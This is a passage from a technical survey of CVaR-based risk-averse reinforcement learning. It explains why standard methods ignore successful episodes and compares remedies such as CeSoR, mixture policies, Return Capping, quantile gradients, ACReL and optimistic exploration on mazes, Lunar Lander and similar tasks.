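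A little randomness in the step costs would break the ties and make the gradient nonzero. But the optimiser would still ignore the successful episodes, because their returns would lie above the quantile, and it would only compare slightly worse failures with slightly better ones.

### The chance of escape

Training can escape from a barrier by luck, because the optimiser estimates the quantile from a finite batch. If a batch happens to contain unusually few failures, the estimated quantile lies above the barrier and the failures receive negative weights. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues limits the probability of this. For a policy with a $\beta$-tail barrier, where $\beta > \alpha$, the chance that it happens at least once in the next $n$ training steps satisfies

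$$P(\text{escape within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; n\, e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2} .$$

The proof first bounds the probability of escape in a single step. Escape requires the share of failures in the batch to fall from its expected value of at least $\beta$ to about $\alpha$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation, gives the exponential term. If escape doesn't happen, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the same bound applies to the next step. Adding the bounds over $n$ steps gives the factor $n$.

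The paper's example has a million steps, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $N = 400$. A typical batch contains at least 100 failures, and escape requires 19 or fewer. The exponent is $-2 \times 400 \times 0.2^2 = -32$, and $e^{-32}$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$. Multiplying by the million steps gives a bound of roughly $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is below the paper's figure of $10^{-7}$. With the barrier of 0.9 seen in the maze, the bound for a run of 250 steps is below $10^{-248}$.

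The theorem gives a weaker bound for narrow barriers. The following values of $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$ are upper limits on the chance of escape in a single step at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Share of tied worst episodes | Batch of 100 | Batch of 400 | Batch of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.14 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 0.25 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1 \times 10^{-14}$ | $1 \times 10^{-139}$ |

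An agent that fails in 6% of episodes may well escape the plateau within a few steps. The theorem also applies to the plain method, in which a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Training with a bonus for random exploration, for instance, would keep changing the policy on a plateau, though without guidance from CVaR.

### Larger batches and a warm start

Greenberg and colleagues found that collecting more data did not help, even though the method uses only 5% of its data. The table shows why. A larger batch estimates the quantile more accurately, and the accurate value lies on the barrier. Ten times as many episodes would put 200 in the tail instead of 20, all with the same return. Smaller batches have a better chance of escape, but with $N = 40$ and a barrier of 0.25, an exact calculation still gives that chance on only about one step in 7,000, and that step would use just two episodes.

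Another idea is a warm start, in which the agent first learns to reach the target under the risk-neutral objective and then switches to CVaR. This removes the initial barrier, since a trained agent seldom wanders. But the risk-neutral agent has learned the short path, so its worst 20 episodes are those with the largest payments to the guard. The update makes the moves that led to those payments less likely, but it doesn't favour the long path over any other alternative.

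The long path takes a series of correct moves, whereas almost any departure from the short path can end in wandering. Each shift from crossing to wandering also improves the objective, because never arriving scores −32 and the short path scores about −68. As guard encounters become rarer and failures exceed 5% of the batch, the quantile settles at −32 and the barrier returns. With the warm start, the agent just reaches the same plateau by a different route, and in the experiments it did not learn the long path either.

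### CeSoR

Greenberg and colleagues propose a remedy called CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation). An episode can go badly because the conditions were hard, as when a guard is present, or because the agent acted badly, as when it wandered. Selecting the episodes with the worst returns does not separate these causes. A risk-averse agent should train under hard conditions, but it also needs examples of good behaviour. CeSoR therefore uses a soft risk level to let successful behaviour reach the optimiser and a separate sampler to make the conditions harder.

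The soft risk level $\alpha'$ starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to the target. At step $m$ of $M$ it is

$$\alpha' = \max\!\left(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{\rho M}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of training after which it reaches $\alpha$. At $\alpha' = 1$ the optimiser uses the whole batch, and no barrier can be wider than that. With $M = 250$ and $\rho = 0.8$, for example, the level passes 0.9 at about step 21, 0.5 at step 105 and reaches 0.05 at step 200. The share of failing episodes has to fall faster than this. An agent that still failed in 60% of episodes when the level reached 0.5 would run into a barrier after all.

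*EPOpt* (2016), a method for training robot controllers on many simulated variants of a task, had already used a simple form of this idea. It trained on all episodes for a few iterations and then only on the worst ones, because focusing on poor episodes from the start might limit the exploration needed to find good ones. CeSoR makes this switch gradually.

The sampler sets the conditions the agent trains under. In the maze, these are the probability that a guard is present and the average size of the payment, and the agent has no access to either. In each training step, the sampler draws part of the batch from the original conditions and the rest from its own, harder distribution. After the episodes, it selects those with the worst returns and changes its distribution to make their conditions as likely as possible. If 60% of the worst episodes had a guard, the sampler sets the guard probability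 in its own distribution to 60%. This is the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events.

The sampler could drift towards ever more extreme conditions, so CeSoR never lets the threshold for "worst" fall below the $\alpha$-quantile of the episodes run under the original conditions. To correct for the changed mix of conditions, it weights each episode by the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability. When the sampler raises the guard's probability from 20% to 60%, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.2/0.6, or a third, and one without a guard has a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2.

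Harder conditions can make training more efficient too. Greenberg and colleagues prove that drawing episodes directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its usual value, provided the error in the quantile is negligible. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a batch of 400 would give an estimate about as precise as one from 8,000 ordinary episodes. The actual sampler can only approach this because it controls the guard and not the agent's moves.

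CeSoR is the algorithm that learned the long path in the tests described earlier.

### Each half on its own

Greenberg and colleagues also tested the two parts of CeSoR separately. Neither solved the maze alone, and they failed for different reasons.

The sampler alone doesn't remove the blindness. It can make the guard appear more often and increase the penalty, but this has no effect on an agent that never enters the guarded zone. The worst episodes still return −32 and still fill the tail. The proof about variance doesn't help here, because reducing the variance of a zero gradient doesn't give it a direction.

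The soft risk level by itself solves that problem but creates another. While $\alpha'$ is close to 1, the agent is practically risk-neutral and prefers the short path, which has the higher mean return. By the hand calculation, the long path becomes better only when the level drops below 0.4, at about step 126 under the schedule above. By then the agent has spent half its training learning to cross the guarded zone, and it faces the same difficulty as an agent with a warm start.

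According to Greenberg and colleagues, the sampler preserves risk aversion while the risk level is still high. The published algorithm only partly explains this. If the weights are exact, they cancel the effect of the extra guards on average, so at $\alpha' = 1$ the agent should still prefer the short path. But each batch contains more evidence about the guards. In 20 crossings of the guarded zone, the agent meets a guard about four times under the original conditions and about 12 times when the sampler sets the guard probability to 60%. The agent is then less likely to settle on the short path after a few lucky batches, and guard encounters are already common in its data when the risk level begins to fall.

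### A car that keeps too far back, and servers that never switch off

The same paper contains two tasks without a maze. Excessive caution in these tasks means setting a quantity too high, which a plot of the agent's path might not reveal.

In a driving game, the agent follows another car that may behave unpredictably. The risk-neutral agent follows closely and has an accident in the paper's sample episode. The agent trained with the standard CVaR method avoids accidents by keeping a distance that Greenberg and colleagues judge too conservative. CeSoR keeps slightly more distance than the risk-neutral agent, enough to prevent all accidents in their tests, and uses the accelerator and brakes slightly less.

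The other task is to decide how many servers to run for a stream of user requests that sometimes has an exceptional peak. The risk-neutral agent fails to cope with the peak. The standard CVaR agent copes by keeping eight servers running all the time. CeSoR normally runs five and adds more when a peak arrives.

Running eight servers all day need not be the best policy, even for someone who cares only about the worst days. On a hypothetical day with a three-hour peak, running eight servers for 24 hours takes 192 server-hours, whereas running five and adding three during the peak takes 129. The flexible policy saves 63 server-hours even on the day of the peak, so it also has the better return in the tail, unless the harm from the delay in starting the extra servers outweighs the saving. An agent that already runs eight servers around the clock won't discover this, because it never practises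 responding to a peak.

In all three tasks, CeSoR achieved both a higher CVaR and a higher mean than the standard method. The large following distance and the idle servers were therefore learning failures under the stated objective, like the waiting in the maze. The explanation is less complete for driving and server allocation, because their returns probably vary too much from episode to episode to form the wide barrier of exactly equal values that the theorem requires. The more general weakness still applies, since the optimiser trains only on bad episodes and learns what to avoid in them.

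### Methods that learn the whole distribution

Greenberg and colleagues show in an appendix that similar limitations apply to distributional reinforcement learning when it optimises CVaR, even though it seems better placed to avoid blindness to success. Distributional methods use every episode, including the successful ones, to learn the full distribution of the returns that may follow each state and action.

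The difficulty also arises when the agent chooses an action, commonly by taking the one whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. Suppose that an inexperienced agent that turns towards the long path at the first junction reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise wanders until the episode ends. The successes make up the top 10% of the learned distribution, but CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ depends only on the worst 5%, where the return is −32. Every other direction that leads to wandering has the same CVaR, so this rule does not favour the long path.

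These methods may still avoid this failure because they estimate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Reliable success near the target can therefore raise the estimates for earlier states, one step at a time, back to the start. This requires the agent to visit the states near the target often enough, and success from those states must be nearly certain despite the noise in its movements.

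A distributional method may also fail because it chooses the action with the best CVaR at each step. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* notes that Lim and Malik found counterexamples in which this rule converges to neither the static nor the dynamic optimum. An agent that follows it can be too cautious, or not cautious enough, even when it has learned every distribution correctly.

### What CeSoR requires

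Greenberg and colleagues describe their risk-level schedule as a heuristic. The risk level falls at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has learned to reach the target, and the theorem doesn't establish how fast it can safely fall. A schedule that adapts to the agent's progress would need sharper probability bounds, which they leave to future work.

The sampler depends on a stronger assumption, that the designer can control some of the training conditions. This is easy in a simulated maze. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that in real driving, a designer could choose the roads or the hours of the day when the car collects data. The designer also has to know which conditions might matter and describe them with adjustable parameters, although the sampler learns which settings are dangerous. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* argues that many tasks don't offer this control and that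 the parameters differ from one domain to the next. Its method and the return caps of Mead and colleagues are therefore meant to bring successful episodes back into training without changing the conditions.

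## Newer training methods tested on mazes

CeSoR brings successful episodes back into training, but only where the designer controls some of the training conditions. Three later methods don't need that control: a mixture of two policies (2024), a cap on high returns (2025) and an extra gradient based on quantiles (2026). In the mazes that test them, an agent can miss the best CVaR either by never reaching the goal or by settling on the short path through the guarded zone. The agent loses a point for each step until the episode ends, so never reaching the goal is the worst outcome by any measure.

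### A policy mixed from two others

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* starts from the observation that a risk-averse agent often needs caution in only a few states. On an empty highway, a cautious driver can behave like a risk-neutral one. The method therefore combines two policies:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a \mid s),$$

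where $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one, and $w(s)$ is the probability of using the adjustable policy in state $s$. The CVaR policy gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$ on the worst episodes, as before. The risk-neutral part learns separately from all the episodes recorded so far, so successful ones also shape the agent's behaviour.

The mixture also breaks up the flat tail, because an agent that follows a good risk-neutral policy part of the time reaches the target more often than an untrained agent. In the maze test, the mixture's returns had no flat tail at the start of training, while the plain CVaR method's gradient was zero most of the time.

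That maze is a 6-by-6 grid with the same rewards and 100-step limit as the later cell-by-cell maze of Mead and colleagues. The risk level was 0.1, each update used 50 episodes, and the results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. A path counted as risk-averse if it headed for the top of the maze and reached the target within 14 steps. The plain CVaR method did not learn a reasonable policy. The mixture learned to avoid the guarded cell, but it had a considerable advantage because its risk-neutral part was an optimal policy computed in advance.

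After training, $w$ was high only around the starting cell because of the maze's layout. According to Mead and colleagues, the short path takes 9 steps and the long one 11. If the paths meet only at the start and the target, an agent that has gone $k$ steps along the long path needs $11-k$ more steps to finish it, or $9+k$ to turn back and take the short path. The short path is then quicker only at $k=0$, so the mixture has to override the risk-neutral policy only in the starting cell.

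In the maze with paths of 6 and 14 steps, the same calculation gives four cells in a row where the risk-neutral policy would turn back. Mead and colleagues did not test the mixture there, but they did on Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land without crashing. In their version, landing on the right earns a bonus with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the bonus has a CVaR of about 70 − 140 = −70, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left and a risk-neutral one on the right. The mixture became risk-neutral. Mead and colleagues think the risk-neutral part interferes with learning where the two policies call for opposite actions.

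A weak risk-neutral policy also hurts the mixture. In another Lunar Lander experiment, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* trained the risk-neutral part for 3,000 episodes and then froze it. The frozen policy landed well by itself, but the mixture learned to land on the safe side less often than it should have. This may be because the frozen policy was trained mostly on states near its preferred routes and was unreliable elsewhere. When the risk-neutral part instead kept learning from the recorded episodes, the agent's return was about the same as a risk-neutral agent's, and it landed on the safe side more often.

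Two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, also moved away from a region with noisy rewards when trained with the mixture, but stayed near their starting point when trained with the plain CVaR method. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* later excluded these two tasks from its tests because agents can earn high returns while wandering near the start, which makes it hard to tell whether they stay there out of caution.

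### Cutting off high returns

Return Capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap $C$ as $C$. The agent maximises

$$J^C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\min(R, C)] .$$

The capped mean is an ordinary expectation, so a standard risk-neutral algorithm can maximise it. If the cap $C$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile of the return under the CVaR-optimal policy $\pi^*$, any policy that maximises the capped mean also maximises CVaR.

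The proof splits the episodes into the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest. The worst ones contribute at most $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*)$ to the capped mean, because capping never raises a return and no policy has a better CVaR than $\pi^*$. The others contribute at most $(1-\alpha)\,C$, because no capped return exceeds $C$. Therefore

$$J^C(\pi) \;\le\; \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*) + (1-\alpha)\,C .$$

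The optimal policy reaches both limits. The returns in its tail are at or below the cap, so the cap doesn't change them, and its other returns are all at least $C$. Any other policy that reaches the same total must also reach both limits, so it also has the best attainable CVaR.

In the maze with paths of 6 and 14 steps, the long path always returns −4, so the correct cap is −4. The hand calculation below ignores discounting and gives the capped mean of each behaviour at the three levels that Mead and colleagues tried as minimum caps.

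| Cap | Long path | Short path | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 4 | −100 |
| −4 | −4 | −12.4 | −100 |
| −40 | −40 | −40.9 | −100 |
| −90 | −90 | −90.0 | −100 |

Without a cap, lucky crossings of the guarded zone make up for unlucky ones, and the short path scores best. A cap of −4 removes the credit for lucky crossings but still counts the losses from unlucky ones, so the short path no longer scores best. It does so again only if the cap rises above about 13. Caps below −4 don't reverse the order, but at −90 the two paths score almost the same, and the score depends only on whether the agent arrives.

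To show the agent which moves helped, the method spreads the capped return over the steps. If $R_t$ is the sum of rewards up to step $t$, the reward used in training is

$$\tilde r_t = \min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C) .$$

With a cap of −90, an agent that waits for 100 steps therefore loses nothing during the first 90 and one point on each of the last ten. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out that these rewards add up to the capped return only if they are not discounted. Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 in their settings, so their proof applies to their experiments only approximately.

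### Choosing the cap

The designer doesn't usually know the quantile of the optimal policy. Return Capping estimates it during training by moving the cap part of the way towards the $\alpha$-quantile $\hat q_\alpha$ of each new batch:

$$C \leftarrow \max\big\{\,C_{\min},\; C + \eta\,(\hat q_\alpha - C)\,\big\} .$$

In the mazes $\eta$ was 0.2. If the cap is −90 and the batch has a quantile of −20, the cap rises to −76.

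The minimum $C_{\min}$ matters most at the beginning, when nearly every episode fails and the batch quantile is the return of a failure. A cap at that level would reduce every success to the same value as a failure, and the gradient would vanish again. Mead and colleagues avoid this by starting the cap at a minimum ten points above the return of an agent that does nothing. This minimum was −90 in the 100-step maze and −151 in their version of the original Guarded Maze.

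A minimum is safe if it does not exceed the optimal policy's quantile. The CVaR of any policy meets this condition, because it is at most the best attainable CVaR, which is at most that quantile. The return from doing nothing is therefore a safe minimum, but adding the extra ten points relies on an assumption. Mead and colleagues argue that some policy should do better than doing nothing wherever a risk-averse policy is worth looking for.

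This assumption fails in mazes where waiting is the best choice, such as the original Guarded Maze at $\alpha = 0.05$ with capped step costs and the long path closed. If the designer set the minimum cap at −22, ten points above the return from waiting, the capped mean would be −32 for waiting and about −24.5 for the short path. An agent trained with Return Capping would then learn to cross the guarded zone, even though waiting has the best CVaR. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal might still welcome this.

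### Return Capping in the mazes and on a road network

Mead and colleagues compared Return Capping with the plain CVaR policy gradient and with CVaR-PPO, a stronger version of it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. CVaR-PPO applies PPO to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and discards the rest. In the continuous Guarded Maze at $\alpha = 0.05$, six runs of each method ended as follows.

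| Method | Long path | Short path | Never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The average in the CVaR-PPO row can mislead. The long path has a CVaR of about −4, the short path −54 and doing nothing −161, so the six runs average roughly −91, which doesn't match any of these behaviors. Three runs never found a way to the target, and one found the short path but didn't replace it with a safer route. These failures call for different remedies, since more exploration might help with the first, but stronger pressure to reach the target could make the second more common.

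In the 100-step maze, at $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR-PPO also consistently learned the long path, but Return Capping learned it in about half as many environment steps.

Return Capping's success in both mazes depended on a low minimum cap. When Mead and colleagues set the minimum to the optimal policy's quantile, the value the proof requires, training tended to settle on the short path. By the hand calculation above, the long path is still 8.4 points better at that cap, so training failed to find the better policy. The short path is easier to find and already gains the agent nearly 90 points over waiting, which leaves little incentive to try longer routes.

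At first, a cap of −90 makes trip length almost irrelevant. An agent that arrives after 60 steps scores as well as one that arrives after 6, so training doesn't push it towards the short path before it has explored others. As the agent's worst episodes improve, the cap rises and the guard's penalties begin to affect training.

In the other navigation task, a simulated car has to cross a network of roads, with $\alpha = 0.05$. The car has at most 32 moves and earns 80 points for reaching its destination. The cost of each road depends on its type and on chance.

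| Road type | Cost with probability 0.4 | Cost with probability 0.3 | Cost with probability 0.3 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 5.9 |
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 6.4 |

The published costs give lanes and highways similar means, but a lane's cost never exceeds 8, while a highway's can be 18. A risk-averse car should therefore take a slightly slower trip on the more predictable lanes.

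Return Capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well here, and the plain CVaR method reached a similar level much later. However, two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues left these two out of their main plot so that the performance of the other six would be visible. They showed all eight in an appendix, where the average is far worse. Varying the minimum cap from −256 to 27 made almost no difference on the road network.

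They also used a betting game similar to the one in which never betting was optimal, but with better odds for a cautious player. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning, and a win doubles the stake. By hand calculation, staking one eighth of the tokens each time gives a CVaR of about 1.2 tokens of profit at $\alpha = 0.2$, so some betting is better than none. The plain CVaR method still learned not to bet. Return Capping did better than both other CVaR methods with all three minimum caps tested.

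### Adding the gradient of the quantile

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* changes how training estimates the gradient, without changing which policy is best. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_\beta(R)\,d\beta .$$

The method adds this average to the objective as a second term. Both terms have the same value, but the quantile version allows the algorithm to learn from every episode. The update direction is

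$$g = (1-\omega)\,g_{\mathrm{CVaR}} + \omega\,g_{\mathrm{quantile}},$$

where $g_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ is the usual gradient from the worst episodes and $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The quantile gradient builds on work by Hau and colleagues, who showed how to calculate, step by step, the best attainable quantile of a whole episode's return.

1. A neural network learns ten quantiles of the remaining return in each state, using all episodes.
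2. At the start of an episode, the algorithm picks a random level $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$ and takes the network's estimate of that quantile as a target.
3. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target to find the return still needed (with discounting, it also divides by $\gamma$). The new level is the lowest one at which the estimated quantile in the next state reaches this amount.
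4. It then compares the actual outcome of the action with the estimated quantile. In the simplest version, the action has a weight of $\beta$ if the outcome is at least as good and $\beta - 1$ if it is worse.

At a level of 0.05, for example, the weight is 0.05 after a good outcome and −0.95 after a bad one. The weights average to zero if 5% of outcomes are bad. If only 2% are bad, the average weight is 0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.03, and the action becomes more likely. A good outcome can thus reinforce the action that led to it, which never happens in the plain CVaR method.

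It is an open question whether these updates always lead to the best policy. The designer can reduce $\omega$ to zero during training, which leaves the plain CVaR method and its convergence guarantee. In Lunar Lander, $\omega$ stayed at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then fell steadily to zero. The maze settings list only a constant value of 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover the maze results.

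The maze test used $\alpha = 0.1$, ten seeds and 20 episodes per update, so only two episodes per update fell in the tail. At this risk level, the noise in the guarded cell lowers the short path's CVaR by about 53 points, far more than the extra steps lower the long path's return. The new method learned the long path quickly and reliably. The plain CVaR method failed because of the flat tail. Predictive CVaR-PG, a 2024 method that weights rewards by the predicted chance of a bad episode, improved at first but eventually failed.

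Return Capping achieved high returns but did not learn the long path in every seed. The high returns indicate that the other runs learned the short path, since an agent that waits loses 100 points. The plain CVaR method failed in the opposite way, with agents that never learned to reach the goal reliably.

Return Capping might not fail in the same way with a better cap. The experiment set the cap to 0, an estimate of the optimal policy's quantile, instead of starting low and letting it rise. Mead and colleagues had found that a minimum cap at the optimal quantile worked worst in both of their mazes and led to the short path. The experiment also replaced PPO with a simpler policy gradient for all methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the algorithm for which Mead and colleagues reported success in all six runs.

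In Lunar Lander at $\alpha = 0.2$, again with ten seeds, only the quantile-gradient method landed on the left nearly 100% of the time. It also had the highest CVaR. Return Capping learned to land almost as well but chose the noisy right side more often, and the mixture policy was only slightly better than the plain CVaR method. Predictive CVaR-PG again failed to learn a reasonable policy.

This version of Lunar Lander is less demanding than the one Mead and colleagues used. The random bonus on the right has a mean of zero, so landing on the left doesn't lower the average return. The same policy can maximise both mean return and CVaR, as Mead and colleagues had noted about an earlier version. The test therefore measures whether an agent learns to avoid needless risk, but not whether it will give up average return for safety, which their 70-point bonus on the right was meant to test.

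In a third task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the rewards become noisy when the cart moves slightly to the right of the centre. The plain CVaR method learned slowly but stayed out of the noisy region most of the time. Return Capping learned to balance well but did not consistently stay out of the noisy region. The quantile-gradient method learned to balance well and also stayed out.

### What the designer has to supply

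Much of the difference between these methods lies in what the designer must provide before training begins.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Failure seen in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy | A good risk-neutral policy, or a way to learn one from recorded episodes | Becomes risk-neutral where the safe and risky policies conflict |
| Return Capping | A suitable minimum cap | Takes the short path if the cap is too high in a maze |
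| Quantile gradients | No knowledge of the optimal return or control of the environment | None in its maze test, but convergence is unproven |
| CeSoR | Control over some training conditions | Not tested in the 2025 and 2026 comparisons |

The return from doing nothing is easy to calculate in a maze, which makes Return Capping practical there. In Lunar Lander, a minimum cap based on that return did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 more training steps to find. With that cap, the agent learned to land on the left without being overly cautious. The CVaR-PPO agent also landed on the left, but it remained very conservative and stopped improving.

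*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* compares its mixture policy directly with CeSoR in the driving game, where CeSoR can control how the leading car behaves. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the mixture had a better mean and CVaR than the plain method, and CeSoR did slightly better still and learned faster. Adding CeSoR's gradual change in risk level to the mixture sped up early learning but did not change the final mean return. Adding control of the leading car as well brought the mixture to about CeSoR's level. Control over the training conditions therefore helped in this task, though the mixture achieved most of the improvement without it.

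## Agents that explore too little to find the goal

The three newer methods help when training wastes successful episodes, but an agent may also have hardly any successes to learn from because it has seldom reached the goal. Caution can prolong this problem, because an agent that avoids every move that might be dangerous never collects the data that would show which of those moves are safe. Several algorithms counter this with optimism, which means that during training the agent rates unfamiliar actions higher than its data justify.

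### A grid with lava

*ACReL* uses a small grid in which an agent has to walk around a patch of lava to reach a goal. The agent loses 0.035 points with each step, gains 1 point for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for stepping into the lava. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or the lava, or after 40 steps. The agent observes only its coordinates. It chooses one of four directions, but with probability 0.1 it moves at random instead. It starts very close to the lava, so the first few steps are the most dangerous.

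The grid is small enough for the authors to compute the CVaR-optimal policies for their three risk levels, 1, 0.04 and 0.01. The best path depends on both $\alpha$ and the amount of noise. When they halved the probability of a random move to 0.05, the optimal paths for 0.04 and 0.01 became identical, because accidental falls were rarer.

They then trained two methods with ten random seeds each. ACReL, the paper's own method, trains the agent against an adversary, while IQN-CVaR is a distributional method that chooses actions by their estimated CVaR. After 5 million steps, they switched off the random moves and recorded which cells each agent visited.

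Most agents reached the goal by a U-shaped path around the lava. Others walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out, which the authors count as a failure to converge.

| Risk level | Learned paths, averaged over seeds | ACReL agents that waited | IQN-CVaR agents that waited | IQN-CVaR after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both slightly overcautious | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
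| 0.04 | ACReL closer to the optimal path | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.01 | Both slightly overcautious | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

At a risk level of 1 the objective is risk-neutral, so it cannot explain the extra caution or the waiting. The paper attributes both to too little exploration. An agent that sees only its own position must first find the goal by chance. An unlucky agent may rarely receive the goal reward, and then it learns to avoid the lava without learning to move toward the goal.

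The scores confirm that waiting is a learning failure. An agent that reaches the goal gets at least 1 − 40 × 0.035 = −0.4, while one that waits gets −1.4. Even walking straight into the lava, which takes two steps, scores better than waiting, at −1.07, and some agents learned to do this. For them, the lava is a way to end the episode with a smaller loss, like the door in the altered Guarded Maze. The table counts only waiting as a failure, so it may understate how many agents never reached the goal.

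These returns are undiscounted. By hand calculation, waiting would score better than entering the lava if the discount factor were below about 0.985, because later step penalties would count for less. For an agent that had never seen the goal, waiting would then be the correct choice based on its experience.

Longer training gives an agent more chances to find the goal by accident. Doubling the training length reduced the number of waiting IQN-CVaR agents from eight to three at the lowest risk level, but the number rose from two to three at a risk level of 0.04. With only ten seeds, a difference of one agent could easily be due to chance.

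### An adversary with a limited budget

The adversary in ACReL makes bad luck more likely. At the start of each episode it has a budget $\eta = 1/\alpha$. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every possible next state by a factor of its choice. No factor may exceed the remaining budget, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The factor $\delta_t$ for the state that actually follows then determines what is left:

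$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.04$ the adversary's budget is 25. If a random move has a 2.5% chance of taking the agent into the lava, the adversary can raise that to 62.5%. Doing so multiplies the probability of the other outcomes by about 0.38, so if the agent survives, the budget grows to 65.

Over a whole episode, the adversary can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most $1/\alpha$. To do the most harm, it puts all the probability on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The agent's mean return against an ideal adversary is therefore its CVaR, which an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can maximise.

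The guarantee holds if both players reach the equilibrium of this game, and the agent's CVaR is nearly optimal if they come close. The convergence proof assumes convex reward and transition functions, which the authors acknowledge is restrictive. The adversary also needs access to the transition probabilities, so the method suits simulators.

In the experiments, the adversary used most of its budget at the start, beside the lava. It intervened less where the agent was far from both the lava and the goal, which left some budget for the end of the path. However, it did not guide the agent towards an undiscovered goal. Two of ten agents waited even at a risk level of 1, where the budget is 1 and the adversary can change nothing, compared with one of ten at the lower risk levels, where the adversary was active.

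### Optimism about untried actions

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, proposed a way to explore deliberately while learning a risk-averse policy. Their agent estimates a distribution of returns for each action in each state. Before using an estimate, it moves some probability from the low end to the highest possible return, $V_{\max}$. If $F(x)$ is the estimated probability of a return of $x$ or less, the optimistic version is

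$$\tilde F(x) = \max\left\{0,\; F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}\right\} \quad \text{for } x < V_{\max},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the amount of optimism. The change removes the worst returns, which are exactly the ones that CVaR depends on.

Suppose $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. After 25 trials, the shift is 0.2, so the optimistic CVaR averages the returns between the 20th and 25th percentiles of the original estimate. The range falls to the 5th to 10th percentiles after 400 trials and the 1st to 6th after 10,000. An action that the agent has tried only once gets the highest possible value, whatever the return on that trial.

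Optimism can break ties between actions that look equally bad, such as directions that all have a CVaR of −32 in the Guarded Maze, by making the agent favour the one it has tried least. Optimistic estimates also raise the estimates of earlier states, so the agent can head towards an unexplored area from several steps away.

Keramati and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $c$, the method overestimates CVaR with high probability. The guarantee covers all risk levels at once, but it applies only to evaluating a fixed policy from recorded data in a task with finitely many states and actions. It does not establish that the agent finds the best policy, or how quickly it learns.

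Their machine-replacement task shows why random exploration can be too slow. A machine passes through 25 states, and in each one the agent can either replace it, which ends the episode, or carry on. Replacement costs about 22 at the start and 10 in the last state. Carrying on past the last state costs 8 on average, but the cost varies widely, so at $\alpha = 0.25$ the best policy is to replace the machine in the last state. An agent that chose at random would reach that state in only about one in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly reached the optimal CVaR, well before an agent that occasionally took random actions to explore.

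In a simulation of insulin treatment, optimism reduced harm during training. The following table gives the share of training episodes in which three simulated patients had dangerously high or low blood sugar.

| Patient | Occasional random actions | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues attribute this to faster learning, because their method does nothing specific to avoid harm while it explores. They recommend it for tasks where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

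### Limiting the tail of a separate cost

Constrained reinforcement learning, as in the earlier torque-limit example, usually limits only the average of a separately counted cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, illustrate this with a two-step task in which moving earns one point and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step meets the limit with an average cost of 1.8, but exceeds it with a cost of 2 in 81% of episodes.

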